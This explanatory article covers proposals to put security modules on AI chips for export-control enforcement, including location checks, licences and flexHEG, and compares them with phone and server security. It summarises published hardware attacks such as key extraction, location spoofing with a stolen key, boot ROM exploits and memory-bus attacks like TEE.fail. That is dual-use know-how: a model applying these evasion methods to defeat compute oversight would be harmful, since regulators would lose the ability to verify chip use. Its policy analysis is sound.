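Several research groups want to use security hardware like a phone's to enforce rules on AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, but officials cannot reliably track a chip after it leaves the country. A protected module on each chip could report the chip's location, prove how the owner has used it, or stop it from working without a current licence.

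Some supporters of security modules on AI chips cite the iPhone as evidence that the modules can work. The comparison is useful but limited, because a phone's security usually protects its owner, while an AI chip's owner may be the one trying to break the chip's security.

### Location checks, usage reports and licences

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the main proposals, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They describe a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require it, a current licence. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating.

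CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains how a location check could work. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key, or any computer near the server could answer for it. Forwarding the message to a distant chip, as owners of altered Android phones do with attestation requests, would take too long. But someone who extracted the key could smuggle the chip abroad and leave the key in an ordinary computer near the server.

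In a licensing scheme, a regulator signs each licence with a private key and the chip checks it with the public key, so the chip doesn't need to hold a secret. When the licence runs out, after a certain time or amount of computation, the chip slows down or stops. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (January 2024) proposes adding this through a firmware update, which existing chips might support within a year if they have certain common security features. A RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues from the same month covers licensing and a second idea called "fixed set", which limits the group of chips that can work together on one training run.

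The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data going in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tampers with it, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

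### What supporters say about phones

The January 2024 report briefly cites the iPhone as an example of on-chip mechanisms that keep out unauthorised apps. It also warns that commercial versions of this technology are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. The later CNAS working paper repeats the warning but calls Apple's Secure Enclave "a highly reliable HEM" (hardware-enabled mechanism). It contrasts the enclave with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a built-in back door.

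The working paper's praise for the enclave is too generous. Blackbird, which exploits an unpatchable flaw in the enclave's boot code, had already been public for four years. The paper also says the enclave ensures that a device runs only legitimate operating systems, but on an iPhone the main processor's startup checks do this for iOS. Jailbreakers have defeated those checks many times. Because they own the phones they attack, they are the closest match in the phone record to a company trying to remove a restriction from its AI chips.

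In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) rely less on phones. They cite Apple's page on the Secure Enclave only when pointing to existing security processors that might meet a minimal version of their requirements. For physical protection, they draw on seals used to monitor nuclear material and on the tamper-responsive enclosures of cryptographic devices made by IBM and Private Machines. Researchers have broken an older IBM device, but nobody has publicly broken the current versions of these devices. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

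### Law and products in late 2026

The main bill in the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered AI chips when companies export them. The department could choose location signals or accept on-site audits instead. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so chips wouldn't necessarily need new hardware.

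In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The AI Diffusion Framework, an earlier set of export rules from January 2025, would have required extensive security measures at some foreign data centres. The Commerce Department dropped it that May.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

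Nvidia has built part of what the bill describes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, partly from communication delays. Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out.

Nvidia's chips also contain many of the components that a security module would need. Petrie and Aarne report that each chip has 10 to 40 small management cores, and that Nvidia appears to have checked their security code mathematically. The chips support confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and code from the server's operator. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that this feature could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

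### When the owner is the attacker

A phone's owner helps protect it by choosing a passcode that the phone doesn't store. This is why a long random password kept the files on a T2 Mac safe even after blackbird. An AI chip can't rely on such a secret when its owner is the attacker, so its security module has to hold every secret it needs inside hardware that the attacker may control for years.

If a thief destroys an iPhone's Secure Enclave, the files stay encrypted. But if an AI chip can run without its security module, its owner can escape the rules by disconnecting the module. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put the guarantee processor on the path that data must take to reach the chip.

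They also consider encrypting something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware, with a key that tampering would destroy. But they point out that one decrypted copy would let an attacker unlock every chip, and that a single dishonest employee could leak it. Apple's encrypted Secure Enclave firmware had the same limitation, since anyone could read it once xerub published a single key.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. Each block checks separately for a valid authorisation, so an attacker gains little by disabling one. This should make physical attacks much harder. It would probably help less against a design mistake like the one in the Secure Enclave's boot code, because all blocks built to the same design would contain the mistake.

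Attackers of AI chips may also have far more resources than the people who have published attacks on phones. A company cheating in secret can involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. But Petrie and Aarne expect that a state secretly violating a treaty could use hundreds of people, and one violating it openly could use thousands of technical experts. Three researchers found the one-byte flaw in Titan M, and attacks by teams that small show only the minimum a state could do.

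### How long the protection has to last, and on how many chips

AI chips become outdated quickly, which limits how long their security modules must resist attack. Petrie and Aarne use figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that an older generation stops being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. The phone results, measured from each chip's first sale, are mixed. Blackbird became public almost four years after the A10 went on sale, and usbliter8 almost seven years after the A13 did. Outsiders first ran code on Titan M after about three years, and on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 after about one.

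The true times may be shorter, because companies such as Cellebrite keep their exploits secret. A state that wanted to train models on restricted chips would have even more reason to do so.

The number of chips also matters. An attacker may need to break into just one to steal a model, but avoiding a licence requirement could mean altering thousands. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train its V3 model. Applying the speeds of three phone attacks to that many devices gives very different results:

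| Attack on a phone | Time for one device | Time for 2,048, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the iPhone 4's fused key with a probe | 3 weeks | 118 years |
| Pulses against MediaTek's boot ROM, at the slower average | 17 minutes | 24 days |
| usbliter8 over USB | 2 seconds | 68 minutes |

These times exclude opening and connecting each device, and an AI chip may be easier or harder to attack than a phone. A state could also run many attacks at once, and 100 probes would cut the time in the first row to 14 months. Still, the table shows how quickly an attacker with a boot ROM exploit could free thousands of chips. Only new hardware would fix the problem permanently, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that a change to the silicon would take one to four years just to reach all the leading designs.

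Stolen keys are a smaller problem if each chip has a different key. An attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that chip, and a regulator might notice the same identity in use in two places. Android's older attestation keys, which were shared between devices, were much riskier. The regulator's signing key would be the most valuable target, since a thief could use it to issue licences for any chip.

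### Inspections and forced updates

An inspector can visit a data centre, count the chips and look for signs of tampering, whereas nobody checks what people do to their phones at home. CNAS therefore suggests making chips tamper-evident first, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark, and working towards tamper-proof hardware later. Tamper evidence could be enough if inspectors occasionally examine the chips.

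The inspections have to be hard to predict. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler prepare. An owner could also report a few altered chips as lost, and attackers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War.

AI hardware is harder to seal than a phone's security chip, which can stay closed for its whole life, because it needs maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians who have to replace parts this often can't leave a large enclosure sealed. Cooling also makes sealing harder, because a single chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat that has to escape.

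Licences could solve the rollback problem that Android makers neglected for years. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware a chip may run. If licences last three months, every chip that still enforces its licence has to install a security fix within about three months or stop working.

A regulator could also refuse to renew the licence of a chip whose attestation key has leaked. This works as long as the part of the chip that checks licences is intact, because a chip that an attacker has altered to skip the check can run without a licence.

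Nvidia mainly objects to the power this gives the regulator. In August 2025, the company argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. It also rejected the comparison with phones, because features such as remote wiping are optional and under the user's control. This is a serious argument against compulsory licences, because a stolen signing key or a flaw in the licence system could put many data centres at risk. It is a weaker argument against a location check that can't switch anything off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rule changes could require approval from several major states, and that some systems could verify claims without enforcing anything.

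### Physical attacks on servers

Attacks on server processors resemble attacks on AI chips more closely than most phone attacks do. Intel and AMD processors offer trusted execution environments that protect a customer's program from whoever runs the server and can produce attestations for it. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on one of these environments in the server's main processor.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. For less than $1,000, they built a device that fits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and records all data passing between them. The processor encrypts this data, but the same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same result. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys, including attestation keys from fully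 updated Intel machines.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge an attestation that a server is protecting its data. The researchers showed that the attacker can also make an AI program appear to run under Nvidia's confidential computing when it has no such protection, without extracting a key from the Nvidia chip. A usage report that relies on the server's processor is therefore only as trustworthy as that processor, however well Nvidia protects its own hardware.

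Battering RAM, an attack published a few weeks earlier by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, used a $50 device on servers with older DDR4 memory. It redirected the processor's memory requests so the researchers could replay old encrypted data, as attackers did with blackbird. Unlike Apple, server makers left replay protection out of their newer designs, partly because it slows down programs that use a lot of memory.

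Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks of this kind, and MediaTek takes much the same position on its phone chips. That is reasonable when a cloud company guards its own servers and has no wish to attack them. It doesn't work for export controls or treaties, where the person with access to the server may be the one making the false report. Six months before TEE.fail, Petrie and Aarne warned that these trusted execution environments were probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access.

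### How much security is enough

Supporters of on-chip rules disagree on the standard a module has to meet. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of flexHEG, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Nothing in the phone record shows that a manufacturer can achieve this. Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard, under which the module only has to make breaking the rules not worthwhile for most owners in most circumstances. They expect inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch some of those who still break them.

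The lower standard is more realistic, and Cellebrite's leaked lists offer some support for it, since they show no passcode guessing for newer iPhones. But an AI chip is worth far more to a state than a typical phone is to the police, so the same level of protection may not deter a state.

The optimists also expect to have time to improve the hardware. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could add adequate protection in 18 months to four years. Doubters question whether policymakers know what they are asking for. *Trusted Chips*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the debate risks distracting from policy problems and that a clear definition of a trusted chip "remains elusive". A module would also have to leave the factory without hidden changes. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives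 enough protection there, and they recommend several layers of defence.

The phone comparison works best for chip owners who want to prove that they follow the rules. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a reliable location report could ease the burden of export controls on companies that haven't diverted their chips. Like a phone's owner, such a company wants its hardware to stay secure. But it might still be unable to convince a regulator, who can't tell from a report alone whether the company is honest.

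Outside testing would help, and CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. Independent researchers have tested phones for years, partly because anyone can buy one cheaply and take it apart. Data-centre chips cost far more, and few independent researchers have access to them.
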